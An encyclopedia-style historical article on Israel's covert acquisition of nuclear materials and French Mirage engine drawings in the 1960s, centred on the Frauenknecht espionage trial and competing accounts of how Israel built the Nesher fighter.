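# Espionage Among Allies and Friendly States over Nuclear and Fighter Aircraft Technology

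## Israel and its suppliers, 1956 to 1969

In espionage among allies, a state secretly takes protected information or material from another state with which it is on good terms. Three accusations against Israel from the 1960s are among the best-known examples. A Swiss engineer, Alfred Frauenknecht, sold Israel the drawings for the engine of the French Mirage fighter, and a Swiss court convicted him. Highly enriched uranium, which can serve as the explosive in an atomic bomb, went missing from a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). Nobody has proved where it went, and the dispute continues. A cargo of uranium ore concentrate also disappeared from the freighter Scheersberg A, in what later writers call Operation Plumbat. The argument about that case is mostly over who in Europe knew.

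All three cases share the same background. Israel was building a nuclear programme and an air force largely with other countries' technology, and during the 1960s some of those countries became less willing to supply it.

### Friends without a treaty

A treaty ally is a state that has formally promised to help defend another, as France, the United States, Belgium and West Germany had promised one another in NATO. Israel had no such treaty with any of them, or with Switzerland, which was neutral. Israel was a friendly state, meaning one on cooperative terms with the country that suffered the loss, with or without a treaty.

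In May 1963 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion wrote to President Kennedy to request a security guarantee. That September, Benjamin Read (1963) recommended a refusal in a State Department memorandum, *John F. Kennedy Administration*, and noted that President de Gaulle of France and Prime Minister Macmillan of Britain had already declined. In October Kennedy replied to Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, that "existing informal arrangements" met Israel's needs (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*). He feared that a formal pact would push the Arab states to seek one with Moscow. In an August 1962 memorandum, also titled *John F. Kennedy Administration*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had likewise advised against "what would in effect be a military alliance".

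French leaders used warmer language. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *De Gaulle Meets with Ben Gurion Pledges Solidarity and Friendship* reports that de Gaulle toasted Israel as France's "friend and ally" at a luncheon in Paris. The agency's advance notice, *Ben-gurion to Meet with French President De Gaulle on June 6* (1961), gives the date. Two years later he turned down the guarantee.

Switzerland could not have offered one. It first officially declared its neutrality in 1674, according to the *Faktenblatt* (2026) of the Swiss foreign ministry, the EDA. Swiss sympathies in 1967 were nonetheless mainly with Israel, according to Blau's *Den Krieg verhindern* (2017). A file of 6 June 1967 in Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, records an Arab protest that a Swiss government statement and Swiss public opinion both favoured Israel, contrary to neutrality. A researcher who had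 found the drafts of that statement thought the complaint justified, according to an interview carried by Swissinfo (2017). A senior official had wanted to strike the offending paragraph, but the foreign minister, Willy Spühler, kept it as a gesture to the Swiss public.

Israel had close dealings with West Germany before the two countries had diplomatic relations. A Swiss report of August 1957, also in Dodis, described relations as much improved since the reparations agreement but not yet normal. The history *Die Aufnahme diplomatischer Beziehungen* ("The Establishment of Diplomatic Relations") reports that in 1960 Israel's leaders preferred German financial and military aid to an exchange of ambassadors.

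People still speak of espionage among allies partly because they use the word "ally" loosely. Onozawa's *A New Approach to the U.S.–Israel Alliance* calls the present American relationship a "de facto alliance" but points out that no agreement contains a collective defence clause, and Time's *The World* used the word "alliance" while noting that there was no treaty. It would be a mistake to read today's closeness back into 1963, when Washington was deliberately avoiding it. But the phrase is partly accurate for the 1960s, because these countries admitted Israeli officials, engineers and buyers to places where they would never have admitted an enemy's.

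### Theft, diversion, false buyers and covert deals

"Espionage" is also a loose term here, since two of the three cases concern material rather than information. It helps to ask who agreed to what in each case.

Theft here means taking something without any consent from the owner. Frauenknecht's taking of the Mirage drawings counts as theft even though he was an insider, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access.

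Diversion is the deliberate removal of nuclear material from its declared use. Safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion, can easily miss it because the person who removes the material may be its lawful holder. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, leased government uranium to NUMEC and relied on the company's records to track it. In minutes from February 1966, reproduced by Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, AEC officials conceded that their system rested on "a presumption of honesty". A shipper that colluded with a foreign government could in theory send more material abroad than the records showed.

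In a purchase under a false end user, the seller agrees to sell and receives the money, but the named customer hides the real one. Israel used this method to recover five missile boats from the French port of Cherbourg in December 1969. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up a shipping company to buy them, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Israel Smuggles Sa'ar Class Missile Boats Out of Cherbourg*.

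Argentina's uranium sales to Israel in the early 1960s were close to pure covert deals, in which the seller willingly supplies a buyer it knows and both hide the sale from others. Argentina disclosed a sale of ten tons in 1962, although Israel had asked for secrecy. A much larger contract the next year stayed out of the international press.

The uranium on the Scheersberg A had a Belgian seller and a West German buyer, and the nature of the case depends on who knew the shipping papers were false. If the seller and the European authorities believed the papers, Israel bought the uranium under a false name. If some of them knew, they were partners in a covert deal that deceived only those who relied on the papers.

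### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. One route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the proportion of U-235. This is difficult because the two isotopes behave alike chemically and differ only slightly in mass, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a small separation many times. Uranium with at least 20 percent U-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons and naval reactors use 90 percent or more.

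The other route needs no enrichment. Technicians make natural uranium into fuel rods and put them in a suitable reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. They then dissolve the spent fuel and chemically extract the plutonium for the bomb, a step called reprocessing or separation.

The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Uranium Processing and Enrichment* describes plutonium as the main material in Israel's weapons. It also cites testimony by Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, that enrichment "on a production scale" began there only in 1979–80. The two missing materials would therefore have been useful to Israel in quite different ways in the 1960s.

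Yellowcake, or concentrated uranium ore, contains the same proportion of U-235 in its uranium as the original rock. To make a bomb from it, a state needs tons of yellowcake, a fuel plant, a reactor and a separation plant. French companies supplied Israel with the reactor and the fuel plant, and the separation plant followed a French design. Yellowcake was therefore a routine input that Israel had to keep buying. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) would have been a shortcut, because tens of kilograms at weapons grade are enough for a bomb and the hard part, enrichment, is already done.

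AEC inspectors found the uranium shortage at NUMEC in early 1965. Israel began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025). Any HEU that reached Israel before then would have arrived when the country had not yet made any bomb material of its own. The timing provides a motive for diverting HEU but falls well short of evidence that anyone did so.

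### Dimona and the search for uranium

Israel's reactor near the town of Dimona, in the Negev desert, grew out of the Suez war. In the autumn of 1956 France, Britain and Israel attacked Egypt and had to withdraw. According to *France and the June 1967 War* (2012), the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, afterwards felt a moral duty to safeguard Israel's security and ordered secret cooperation in nuclear technology. France and Israel concluded a confidential nuclear agreement in 1957. Hogan's *Democracy, Duplicity and Dimona* (2010) dates the start of construction to late 1957 or early 1958 and mentions heavy water from Norway, which allows a reactor of this type to run on natural uranium.

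The agreement secretly included a six-storey underground separation plant, which Cohen and Burr explain very few people on either side knew about. In December 1960 Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that Dimona was a research reactor. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) made public a US intelligence committee report from that same month, which concluded that the site would have a separation plant and was meant for weapons. Israel completed the plant by 1965, hid it from visiting American inspectors, and assembled two or three nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war.

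Israel's nuclear program at Dimona depended on a supply of uranium. Israel had tried to extract its own from phosphate deposits in the Negev but judged the process too expensive. In March 1964 Jacob Koop, a Canadian intelligence analyst, estimated that steady production of weapons-grade plutonium would take around 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year. His study is among the British and American papers that the National Security Archive published in *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013). Those papers are also the best evidence for what happened to the French supply.

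France had provided the first uranium. Apparently in the spring of 1963, the French Foreign Ministry cut off deliveries to stop the weapons programme. Jacques Martin, the ministry's nuclear expert, told American diplomats in January 1964 that Israel had refused to sign an agreement to buy only from France, that Dimona could run for only a few weeks without fresh fuel, and that the Israelis would most likely turn to Belgium and Argentina. In March the Israelis were still demanding to know why France was holding up shipments.

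It is less clear how complete the stoppage was or how long it lasted. In June 1964 another French official, Jean-Marie Soutou, told a British diplomat that France would deny Israel further aid if it tried again to buy uranium elsewhere. This would be an odd threat if no aid remained to be withdrawn, so it is safer to call the stoppage a suspension than a final end. The documents do establish that the trouble began in 1963, four years before the French arms embargo, and that it had a different cause, namely that French officials wanted control over what Israel did with the reactor. Some of the politicians who had made the 1957 agreement had understood it as help towards an Israeli deterrent, which their successors did not want.

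Soutou also admitted that the agreement was "loosely drafted" and did not forbid Israel to put other countries' uranium into Dimona. France could block sales where it had influence, and in 1963 it bought up uranium in Gabon, its former colony, that Israel had tried to obtain without safeguards. It had no such influence over Argentina, which agreed in late 1963 to sell Israel at least 80 tons of yellowcake. The Argentine government had authorised the sale of up to 100 tons on a general promise of peaceful use, without inspections. When American diplomats asked where the material was, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, said he would inquire.

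The 80 to 100 tons of uranium oxide that Israel bought from Argentina would have yielded roughly 68 to 85 tons of uranium, since the pure oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight. At Koop's rate, that would have lasted between three and a half and five years. Deliveries began in 1963 or 1964, so the stock would have been running low towards the end of the decade. But in June 1965 a British diplomat put Israel's total purchases at 190 tons, which would have lasted roughly twice as long. The larger figure makes it harder to argue that Israel was desperate for yellowcake by 1968. Israeli records that might settle the matter remain closed.

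### LAKAM

The programme needed many things besides uranium, and Israel set up the Science Liaison Bureau, known by its Hebrew acronym LAKAM, to find them. It was founded in 1957, the year of the nuclear agreement with France, and its first head, Binyamin Blumberg, was a security officer. LAKAM's job was to gather scientific and technical intelligence, at first for the nuclear project, and to protect the project's secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lekem* (another spelling of the acronym) notes that it used both open and covert sources. It sometimes bought through front companies. Israel disbanded LAKAM in 1986, after American agents arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who had been passing it classified documents.

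LAKAM worked mainly in friendly industrial countries because they had reactor technology and jet engine designs, and an Israeli could ask technical questions there without arousing much suspicion. Israel's Arab neighbours were the military threat, but they had no such technology worth taking. Some of LAKAM's people held posts as science attachés at embassies, where meeting scientists and company directors was part of the job. FBI reports that Mattson cites describe contacts of this kind between NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, and Israeli officials in Washington. Such contacts are difficult to interpret afterwards because an attaché could have made the same visit to collect secrets or to arrange a legitimate joint venture.

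A reported CIA study ranked the Arab states first among the targets of Israeli intelligence, secret American policy towards Israel second, and scientific data third. Iranian militants circulated the study after seizing the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. In JTA's *CIA Report Termed a Cheap Invention* (1982), Yaacov Kruze, a former Israeli intelligence official, called it suspect, arguing that the CIA was unlikely to have sent such a sensitive paper to Tehran. His objection concerns the document's origin. The ranking is what one would expect of a country in Israel's position, so it adds little to the case either way.

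### The Mirages and the embargo

France was also Israel's main arms supplier. In the 1950s Washington preferred to leave that role to the French, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Israel Sign MOU Marking Start of Strategic Alliance*. French Mirages were the core of the Israeli air force. In the mid-1960s their manufacturer, Dassault, designed a cheaper model for attacking ground targets, the Mirage 5. It had no nose radar and carried 32 percent more fuel than the earlier Mirage III C. Israel signed for fifty on 7 April 1966, according to Dassault Aviation's *Mirage 5*, and the type first flew on 19 May 1967.

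Two weeks later France stopped arms sales to the region. *The conflicts in the Near and Middle East*, from the research centre CVCE, dates the general embargo from 3 June 1967, two days before the Six-Day War began, though newspapers at the time often placed it after the outbreak. The embargo formally applied to all the parties but hurt Israel most, because it was the one flying French aircraft.

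Israel had paid for the fifty jets by the end of 1968, but it is uncertain whether it had done so by June 1967, although writers usually describe them as already paid for. JTA's *French Government Refuses to Lift Embargo on Jet Fighters for Israel* reported payment "in toto or in large part" before the war. In February 1968, a Reuters dispatch in The Press, *Arms for Israel*, said that Israel had paid and should have received the aircraft the previous November. But JTA's *Israel Denounces Embargo Sees French Policy Approaching That of Its Enemies*, from January 1969, dated the full payment to the spring of 1968. Payment in instalments would explain most of the discrepancy. It would also mean that Israel kept paying for aircraft it could not collect, presumably in the hope that de Gaulle would relent.

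On 28 December 1968 Israeli troops used French-supplied helicopters to raid Beirut airport, where they destroyed thirteen commercial aircraft. On 4 January 1969 de Gaulle extended France's arms embargo on Israel to spare parts, ammunition and some naval equipment, according to JTA's *See French Embargo on War Materiel as Move to Weaken Israel*. The French government gave the use of the helicopters as one reason, JTA reported in *Paris Says Use of French-made Helicopters in Beirut Raid Was Factor* (1969). Informed sources told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that de Gaulle had not consulted his ministers, and that the Israelis learned of the decision when customs officers began to stop shipments.

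For eighteen months France withheld new Mirages from Israel but kept supplying parts for the old ones. In January 1969 it extended the embargo to parts, which threatened the aircraft Israel already flew. Israeli defence sources claimed that local industry could make almost all the parts needed, though they conceded that the air force would suffer most. This sequence explains why *France and the June 1967 War* says the embargo was not effective until 1969, and why Dassault Aviation blames the January 1969 measure for the loss of the fifty jets, which went to the French air force.

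Making an engine part to the original standard requires the original drawings, and Switzerland had them too. It also flew Mirages, and the Swiss firm Sulzer, where Frauenknecht headed a department, built their engines under license. The Swiss prosecutor dated the start of his deliveries to the autumn of 1968, according to JTA's *Israelis Have No Comment on Report That Stolen Mirage III Plans*, some months before France cut off the spare parts.

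## The Mirage engine drawings and what Israel gained from them

Alfred Frauenknecht admitted in court that he had sold Israel about 200,000 documents on the Atar, the jet engine of the Mirage fighter, for $200,000. Nobody seriously disputes this, but aviation writers disagree about what Israel gained from the documents. In the early 1970s Israel Aircraft Industries delivered 61 close copies of the Mirage 5 under the name Nesher. Some writers trace the Nesher to the Swiss drawings Frauenknecht sold, some to documents Israel already held, and others to secret help from Dassault, which designed the Mirage.

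### How the drawings left Winterthur

The Swiss parliament voted in 1961 to buy 100 Mirages, which Swiss industry was to build under licence. The programme ran so far over budget that in 1964 parliament set up the first committee of inquiry in its history and cut the order to 57. Sulzer made the Atar engines at Winterthur. The Atar came from Snecma, a state-owned French firm separate from Dassault, although news reports usually said that Dassault had granted Sulzer its licence.

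To build a jet engine, a factory needs not only pictures of the finished parts but also the permitted error on every dimension, the alloy and heat treatment for each piece, and instructions for the tools that shape it. A licensee has to get all this from the designer, and Frauenknecht, as a department head, had access to it. The Swiss attorney general, Hans Walder, accused him of selling plans, records and tooling instructions. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Swiss officials said the material also included models, some engine parts and detailed plans of the machines that made the parts.

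The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Engineer on Trial for Selling Secret Plans of Mirage Engine* reports Frauenknecht's testimony that he first met Israelis in 1966, at a study group Snecma organised in Paris. Israel flew aircraft with the Atar engine and Sulzer built it, so Israeli and Swiss engineers had ordinary reasons to attend. He testified that his Israeli "friends" asked for his help in a "difficult period", both then and on later occasions. The Paris meeting took place before the war and the embargo that he later gave as his reasons. The relationship may therefore have started as a professional acquaintance that the Israelis later made use of.

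In April 1968 an Israeli brigadier general met Frauenknecht at the Ambassador Hotel in Zurich and begged him not to abandon his friends. Frauenknecht said that he then tried to get his immediate superior, Hans Schmidt, a colonel in the Swiss air force, to "exchange information" with the Israeli, but failed. If this testimony is true, Schmidt had heard of Israel's interest some months before the first crate left Switzerland. It is unclear whether he warned anyone.

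One of Frauenknecht's duties was to destroy drawings after Sulzer had copied them onto microfilm. He kept the originals and burned old newspapers in the factory incinerator instead. The firm expected the originals to disappear, and anyone who needed a drawing could use the microfilm, so the theft was hard to notice. To catch him, Sulzer would have had to check what went into the fire, and evidently nobody did.

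The Press' *Mirage Plans* (1971), a Reuters dispatch from the trial, put the weight of the documents at more than two tons in 20 big cases. That is about ten grams per document, roughly the weight of a sheet of ordinary paper twice the size of a letter, so the weight is compatible with the reported number of documents. Walder had also spoken of 20 crates, while Frauenknecht remembered 24. Swiss officials said that the crates crossed the Rhine by barge at night and that Israeli agents picked them up in West Germany. The officials believed that a relative had handed them over, meaning Frauenknecht's cousin Joseph, a chauffeur.

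### The arrest and the attachés

The police arrested Frauenknecht on 23 September 1969, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. A later dispatch from the same agency gives 26 September, probably by mistake, because that was the day Walder announced the charges. Walder called the case the biggest espionage affair in Switzerland since the Second World War. He told the press what the engineer had confessed to, but the agency's dispatches don't explain how the police found him out. It is therefore unclear whether Sulzer's controls eventually worked, as a report from an alert colleague would suggest, or never did, as a chance discovery somewhere along the route would suggest.

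Israel at first refused to comment. Its Foreign Ministry then told reporters that Switzerland had made no diplomatic approach, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. On 6 October, Switzerland sent a note accusing the Israeli military attaché, Colonel Zvi Alon, of involvement. It declared both Alon and his predecessor, Brigadier General Nehemia Kein, *persona non grata*. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Will Answer Swiss Note on Alleged Theft*, Alon belonged to the embassy in Rome and was also accredited to Switzerland, while Kein had already gone home. Kein is almost certainly the general at the Zurich hotel, whom the trial report calls Menachem Kain.

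Israel called the charges "unwarranted" in a reply that Gideon Rafael, the director general of the Foreign Ministry, handed to the Swiss ambassador, Hans Hess. According to a ministry spokesman's summary in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Tells Swiss Charges Against Aide in Alleged Jet Plans Theft*, Israel denied knowing of any activity by its embassy staff in Bern that could be construed as harmful to Swiss security or national interests. This denial is narrow, since an Israeli official could have signed it while believing that French engine drawings were no part of Swiss security. The summary also contains no denial that Israel had received the drawings.

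It is uncertain which Israeli service ran the operation. The Swiss accusation against two successive military attachés points towards the armed forces or the defence ministry, but this is weak evidence, since one service can borrow another's officer to make an approach. The best-known popular version credits the Mossad, according to MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), a history on the website of a company that sells flights in military jets. The task would also have suited LAKAM, which collected technical secrets, but its name does not appear in the Swiss charges or the agency's trial reports.

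### The trial

The case came before five judges of Switzerland's highest criminal court in Lausanne in April 1971. Frauenknecht admitted the facts but denied breaking the law, so the two sides argued about whether he had an excuse and how much harm he had done.

Frauenknecht's lawyer, Manfred Kuhn, asked for an acquittal under the principle of "assistance to a person in danger". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Attorney Calls for Frauenknecht's Acquittal* reported that he said this principle overrode other considerations and applied to states as well as individuals. On this argument, Israel was in danger because France had refused to deliver the fifty Mirages Israel had bought. But such a rule normally covers an emergency in which nobody else can help. By the time of the arrest, the United States was already delivering Phantom fighters to Israel, and even in 1968 the danger was a future shortage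 of aircraft and parts. Accepting the defence would also have allowed any employee to give his employer's secrets to any foreign state in trouble.

A second defence lawyer, Ernst Bucher, denied that Switzerland had suffered any harm. He said that many countries that owned Mirages or built them under licence already knew what his client had passed on. His argument has some merit, because the Atar engine was fairly well known by 1968. But a country that only flies an aircraft learns how to maintain it, which takes much less knowledge than making it. Israel had flown Mirages for years and still paid for the Sulzer documents, so it presumably could not get such complete information elsewhere.

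The prosecutor, Jacob Muller, was less concerned with military secrecy than with Switzerland's reputation as a customer. He predicted that the affair would give the country "great difficulty" in obtaining modern weapons, technical know-how or licences to build aircraft, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Prosecutor Demands 7 Year Prison Term for Frauenkhecht*. This was the better argument on harm, because a foreign designer trusts the licensee not to pass on its drawings and would be harmed by a leak even if the engine were already in service around the world. Muller asked for seven years at hard labour if the judges found treason under the military penal code, and six if they found only the lesser offence of passing on military and economic information.

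The court convicted Frauenknecht of economic espionage and treason on Friday, 23 April, and sentenced him to four and a half years at hard labour. He lost his civil rights for two years, and the court recommended his expulsion from the Swiss army. It acquitted his cousin, for whom Muller had sought a suspended sentence of ten months. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor* also reported that the authorities had confiscated the money, and that Kuhn hoped Israel and world Jewry would now help Frauenknecht and his wife.

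Other Swiss citizens who spied for Israel had received far lighter sentences. The Zurich District Court sentenced Wilhelm Naef, a mechanic, to three months and Johann Neeser, a clerk, to five months for copying documents at an Egyptian-controlled engineering firm and giving them to Israel. It suspended both sentences and fined each man $70, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Sentenced in Switzerland on Charges of Spying for Israel*. They too had committed economic espionage, but their documents belonged to that firm, while Frauenknecht's concerned a Swiss air force weapon and a promise Switzerland had made to France.

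### Sympathy and money

Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish, told the court he had felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people after the Six-Day War. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel* adds that he worried about the Soviet Union rebuilding Egypt's forces while France withheld arms from Israel. He died of a heart attack in January 1991, at 64.

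Most of his compatriots also sympathized with Israel after the war, almost unanimously according to a diplomatic document in Dodis. His attempt to bring in Schmidt also fits sympathy better than a purely commercial motive, since a man who only wanted money would have had little reason to tell an air force colonel. However, the story about Schmidt comes from Frauenknecht, who was on trial and needed it for his defense.

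The payment was 860,000 Swiss francs, or $200,000 at the exchange rate of the day. (The Reuters dispatch gives 85,000 francs, about $18,000, but the other reports agree on the larger sum, and the Reuters writer seems to have dropped a digit.) A Sulzer spokesman had called his salary "comfortable", so he was not in obvious need. The judges found that greed had not driven him but that he had been interested in becoming rich. Both may well be true, since he could have wanted to help Israel and also wanted to be paid for it. The distinction had little practical value for his employer, because a check on his debts or spending before 1968 would probably have found nothing wrong.

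### Three explanations of the Nesher

IAI began manufacturing the Nesher in 1969. Its airframe (the aircraft's structure without the engine and equipment) was identical to that of the Mirage 5. Israeli engineers added their own electronics, a British ejection seat and the ability to carry more types of missile. By February 1974 the air force had received 51 single-seat fighters and ten two-seat trainers. Israel never officially obtained a licence from Dassault.

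According to MiGFlug, whose sources include a 2012 *Aviation History* article by Gary Rashba, the official Israeli account is that Israel already had a complete set of Mirage drawings before the embargo. Dassault had developed the Mirage 5 at Israel's request, and the retired air force commander David Ivry disputes the story of stolen blueprints because Israeli engineers had worked closely with French ones on the Mirage's ground-attack features. The account is more plausible because the Mirage 5 was largely a simplified version of the Mirage III, which Israel had flown since 1962, so drawings of the older aircraft would have provided most of what was needed for the new one.

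It is unclear, though, what "before the embargo" means. The Mirage 5 first flew two weeks before France stopped sales in June 1967. It would be surprising if Dassault had finished a full set of production drawings by then, let alone given one to a customer that had ordered complete aircraft. If the phrase refers to January 1969, when France also cut off spare parts, Israel had another eighteen months to collect documents, and the claim is much easier to believe. But it is also a weaker denial, because the first Swiss crates had arrived by then.

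The popular version credits espionage. The National Interest's *Israel Wanted the Mirage 5 Fighter from France* says that Israel resorted to industrial espionage to get the specifications and then reverse-engineered the aircraft. The best evidence for this version is the Swiss trial, which established the number of documents, the price and the route. The rival accounts have no comparable judicial record. Defenders of this version can also point out that the engine was the hardest part of the aircraft to copy. Reuters described the documents as "enabling Israel to manufacture engines", and without engines even excellent airframe drawings would not have been enough to build a working fighter.

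According to the remaining account, Dassault helped. Doug Dildy and Pablo Calcaterra, in a 2017 book on the Falklands air war, in which Argentina flew the Nesher, maintain that the company discreetly supplied jigs to hold parts in position during assembly, along with fixtures and many airframe components. They write that these came through a consortium of IAI and the American firm North American Rockwell, which bought a manufacturing licence in January 1968. The first airframes reportedly came directly from Dassault, without engines, weapons, electronics or seats.

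19FortyFive's *Kfir*, an article on a defence news site, outlines a bolder version in which the Frauenknecht story was partly a cover. In this version, Rockwell arranged for a batch of Mirage 5s to reach Israel through disguised subcontracts, with different European suppliers building the fuselages, wings and engines. The account is usually attributed to the aviation writer Tom Cooper. Other enthusiasts have been rude about it, for instance in the online discussion *Mirages I*, but have not produced documents of their own. Some writers go further and claim that the French air force shipped fifty dismantled Mirages to Israel in crates and kept Israel's fifty in exchange.

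Several accounts combine espionage with French help. Michel, who wrote *Israel's "Young Lion"* as the historian of a US Air Force wing, states that Dassault and an underground network of sympathisers helped Israel obtain a full set of plans for both the aircraft and the engine. The aviation history site AirVectors attributes the specifications to Israeli intelligence but suspects that Dassault assisted while the French government deliberately ignored it, though it concedes that nobody has ever proved this. MiGFlug quotes a retired IAI executive who called the Nesher a "build-to-print agreement", which means that a factory makes parts exactly to somebody else's drawings. An agreement normally has two parties, so if the executive chose his words with care, he was describing French consent.

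### Engine drawings and airframes

The first reason to doubt the popular version is that Frauenknecht worked on engines. Engine drawings include some facts about the aircraft, such as where the engine attaches, how much air it needs and how much it weighs, but not the internal structure of the wing, the shape of the fuselage frames or the layout of the hydraulics. A manufacturer could not have built the airframe from the 200,000 documents alone.

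Loose reporting probably helped exaggerate the story. In September 1969 the Jewish Telegraphic Agency wrote that the engineer had sold plans for an improved version of the Mirage fighter. Its account of the verdict described material on the manufacture of the Mirage III C, though Sulzer made engines for the Swiss model, the Mirage III S. The agency also called the Mirage IV, France's nuclear bomber, the backbone of Israel's air force. A reader who took these reports literally would have concluded that Sulzer built whole Mirages and that Israel had bought the plans for one.

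Airframe drawings may also have come from Switzerland, since other Swiss plants needed them for licensed production. But neither Walder nor the prosecutor is on record as accusing Frauenknecht of taking them, and both had strong reason to describe the loss as large. The Swiss documents therefore cannot account for the Nesher's airframe. Israel must have got the airframe design from documents it already had, from Dassault, or by measuring its own Mirages.

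The popular version is much stronger for the engine. Israel owned Atars and could have taken one apart, but measuring a used turbine blade would give only that blade's dimensions after wear, not the tolerances the designer allowed. A laboratory can analyse the alloy, but the heat treatment that gave the metal its strength is much harder to work out. The Sulzer papers contained this kind of information. Even Dildy and Calcaterra, who emphasise Dassault's role, write that the Swiss documents, together with the engines Israel already had, allowed it to manufacture its own.

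This also explains why Israel might have wanted help from both places. Dassault was a private company that had lost a large order because of its government's decision, so it had a commercial reason to oblige its customer, but it did not make the Atar engine. Snecma did, and as a state firm it was less able to defy the government. An Israeli buyer who had quietly arranged to get airframes would still have needed another source for the engine.

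### The dates

Some published histories date the Nesher prototype's first flight to September 1969, and others to September 1971.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1966 | Israel signs for fifty Mirage 5s |
| June 1967 | France stops deliveries of aircraft |
| January 1968 | North American Rockwell buys a licence, on Dildy and Calcaterra's account |
| April 1968 | The Israeli general meets Frauenknecht in Zurich |
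| Autumn 1968 | The first Swiss documents reach Israeli agents |
| January 1969 | France also stops spare parts |
| September 1969 | The Swiss police arrest Frauenknecht; the Nesher first flies, on the earlier dating |
| May 1971 | The Israeli air force receives its first aircraft |
| September 1971 | The Nesher first flies, on the later dating |
| February 1974 | The air force receives the last one |

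The later date can hardly be right if the air force took delivery of an aircraft in May 1971. Writers who use it may mean the first flight of some later production aircraft. The earlier date fits the deliveries but makes the popular version less plausible, because it leaves at most about a year between the arrival of the first Swiss papers and the flight. In that time IAI or a partner would have had to sort the documents, make the tools, produce the parts and test a complete jet engine. Israel had barely begun to build an engine industry. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's September 1969 report mentions a new factory near Jerusalem, in partnership with the French firm Turbomeca, and an American engine company that its Israeli buyers were still moving to a site near Lydda. Both reportedly made only civilian engines. If a Nesher flew that month, it almost certainly used a French-made Atar.

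The same date makes it less likely that IAI built the first airframe from drawings alone. The company started manufacturing in 1969, and nine months is very little time to tool up for a supersonic fighter and fly one. Ready-made components from France would explain the speed, but so would an earlier, unannounced start or a prototype converted from a Mirage already in Israeli service. The early date is therefore some evidence of French help but does not prove it.

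Dildy and Calcaterra's version is also more plausible than it sounds, because France kept supplying parts for Israel's older Mirages until January 1969. The Mirage III and the Mirage 5 shared much of their structure, so in 1968 Dassault could have sent wing panels or fuselage sections through customs as spares for the aircraft it was still allowed to support. This does not show that it did so.

The Zurich meeting raises more problems for the claim that the spy story was a cover. Three months after the supposed deal with Rockwell, an Israeli general was pleading with a Swiss engineer. If the deal included engines from a European supplier, as claimed, Israel had little need to spend $200,000 and endanger its relations with Switzerland to learn how to make them. It might have wanted the drawings for spare parts, but an invented story would not have required two tons of genuine documents. Israel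 should also have welcomed the publicity if the story was a cover, yet it denied the charges, and the Swiss prosecutor was the one who made the affair public.

A weaker form of the claim, which requires no planning, survives this objection. Once the arrest had made headlines, everyone involved in any secret French help would have been content to let the public believe that a Swiss engineer was Israel's only source, because that story made Israel look resourceful and Dassault innocent.

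The exchange of fifty crated Mirages is the least convincing variant. It seems plausible partly because Israel ordered fifty single-seaters and later received 51 single-seat Neshers. But IAI also delivered ten trainers, when the original order had included only two, and it spread the deliveries over almost three years, at just under two aircraft a month. That looks like factory production. Finished jets would have needed only reassembly, and an air force short of aircraft since 1967 would hardly have waited until 1974 for the last of them.

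Air Force Magazine's *Kfir* (2013) reports that IAI produced the Kfir, the Nesher's successor, "without a valid airframe license from Dassault". This is evidence against an open, valid licence, but much weaker evidence against a secret one, because Dassault would have had to deny it for as long as the embargo lasted and probably long afterwards.

### The American engine in the Kfir

The successor, the Kfir, is another test of what the Swiss drawings were worth. Its prototype flew in June 1973, according to MiGFlug, and the air force took the type into service in 1975. The Kfir kept the Mirage's general form but used the General Electric J79, the American engine that also powered the Phantom. Israel had begun to receive Phantoms in 1969, along with a licence to build the J79. IAI's engineers chose it over the British Rolls-Royce Spey.

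The J79 gave about 17,900 pounds of thrust with afterburner, roughly 30 percent more than the 13,700 or so from the Nesher's Atar. It also ran hotter, and IAI had to shorten and widen the rear fuselage, enlarge the air intakes, add a cooling scoop at the base of the fin and wrap the engine in a titanium heat shield. None of these changes came from the drawings stolen from Sulzer, which stopped mattering once IAI adopted the J79. Accounts that trace a direct line from the drawings through the Nesher to the Kfir overlook this change. IAI built about 220 Kfirs, more than three times as many as Neshers, all with engines that Israel had obtained by contract.

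The contract's drawback was that Israel needed Washington's approval for each export of the Kfir, because the J79 was an American design. The Carter administration twice blocked a sale of 24 aircraft to Ecuador worth around $150 million, and the Reagan administration approved a smaller sale in 1981. A stolen design would have carried no such condition, but it would have come without a manufacturer to answer questions and supply improvements, and Israel evidently thought that support was worth the restriction.

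The Swiss drawings therefore had real but limited value. They could have helped Israel make parts for the Mirages it already flew, which became urgent in January 1969, and make or overhaul engines for the Neshers between 1971 and 1974. Nesher pilots claimed more than a hundred victories in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, and the Jewish Virtual Library credits two individual Neshers with 13 and 12. Neshers shot down at least two Mirage 5s from Libya. Israel had painted large yellow triangles on its own Mirages and Neshers so that its pilots could tell them from enemy Mirages.

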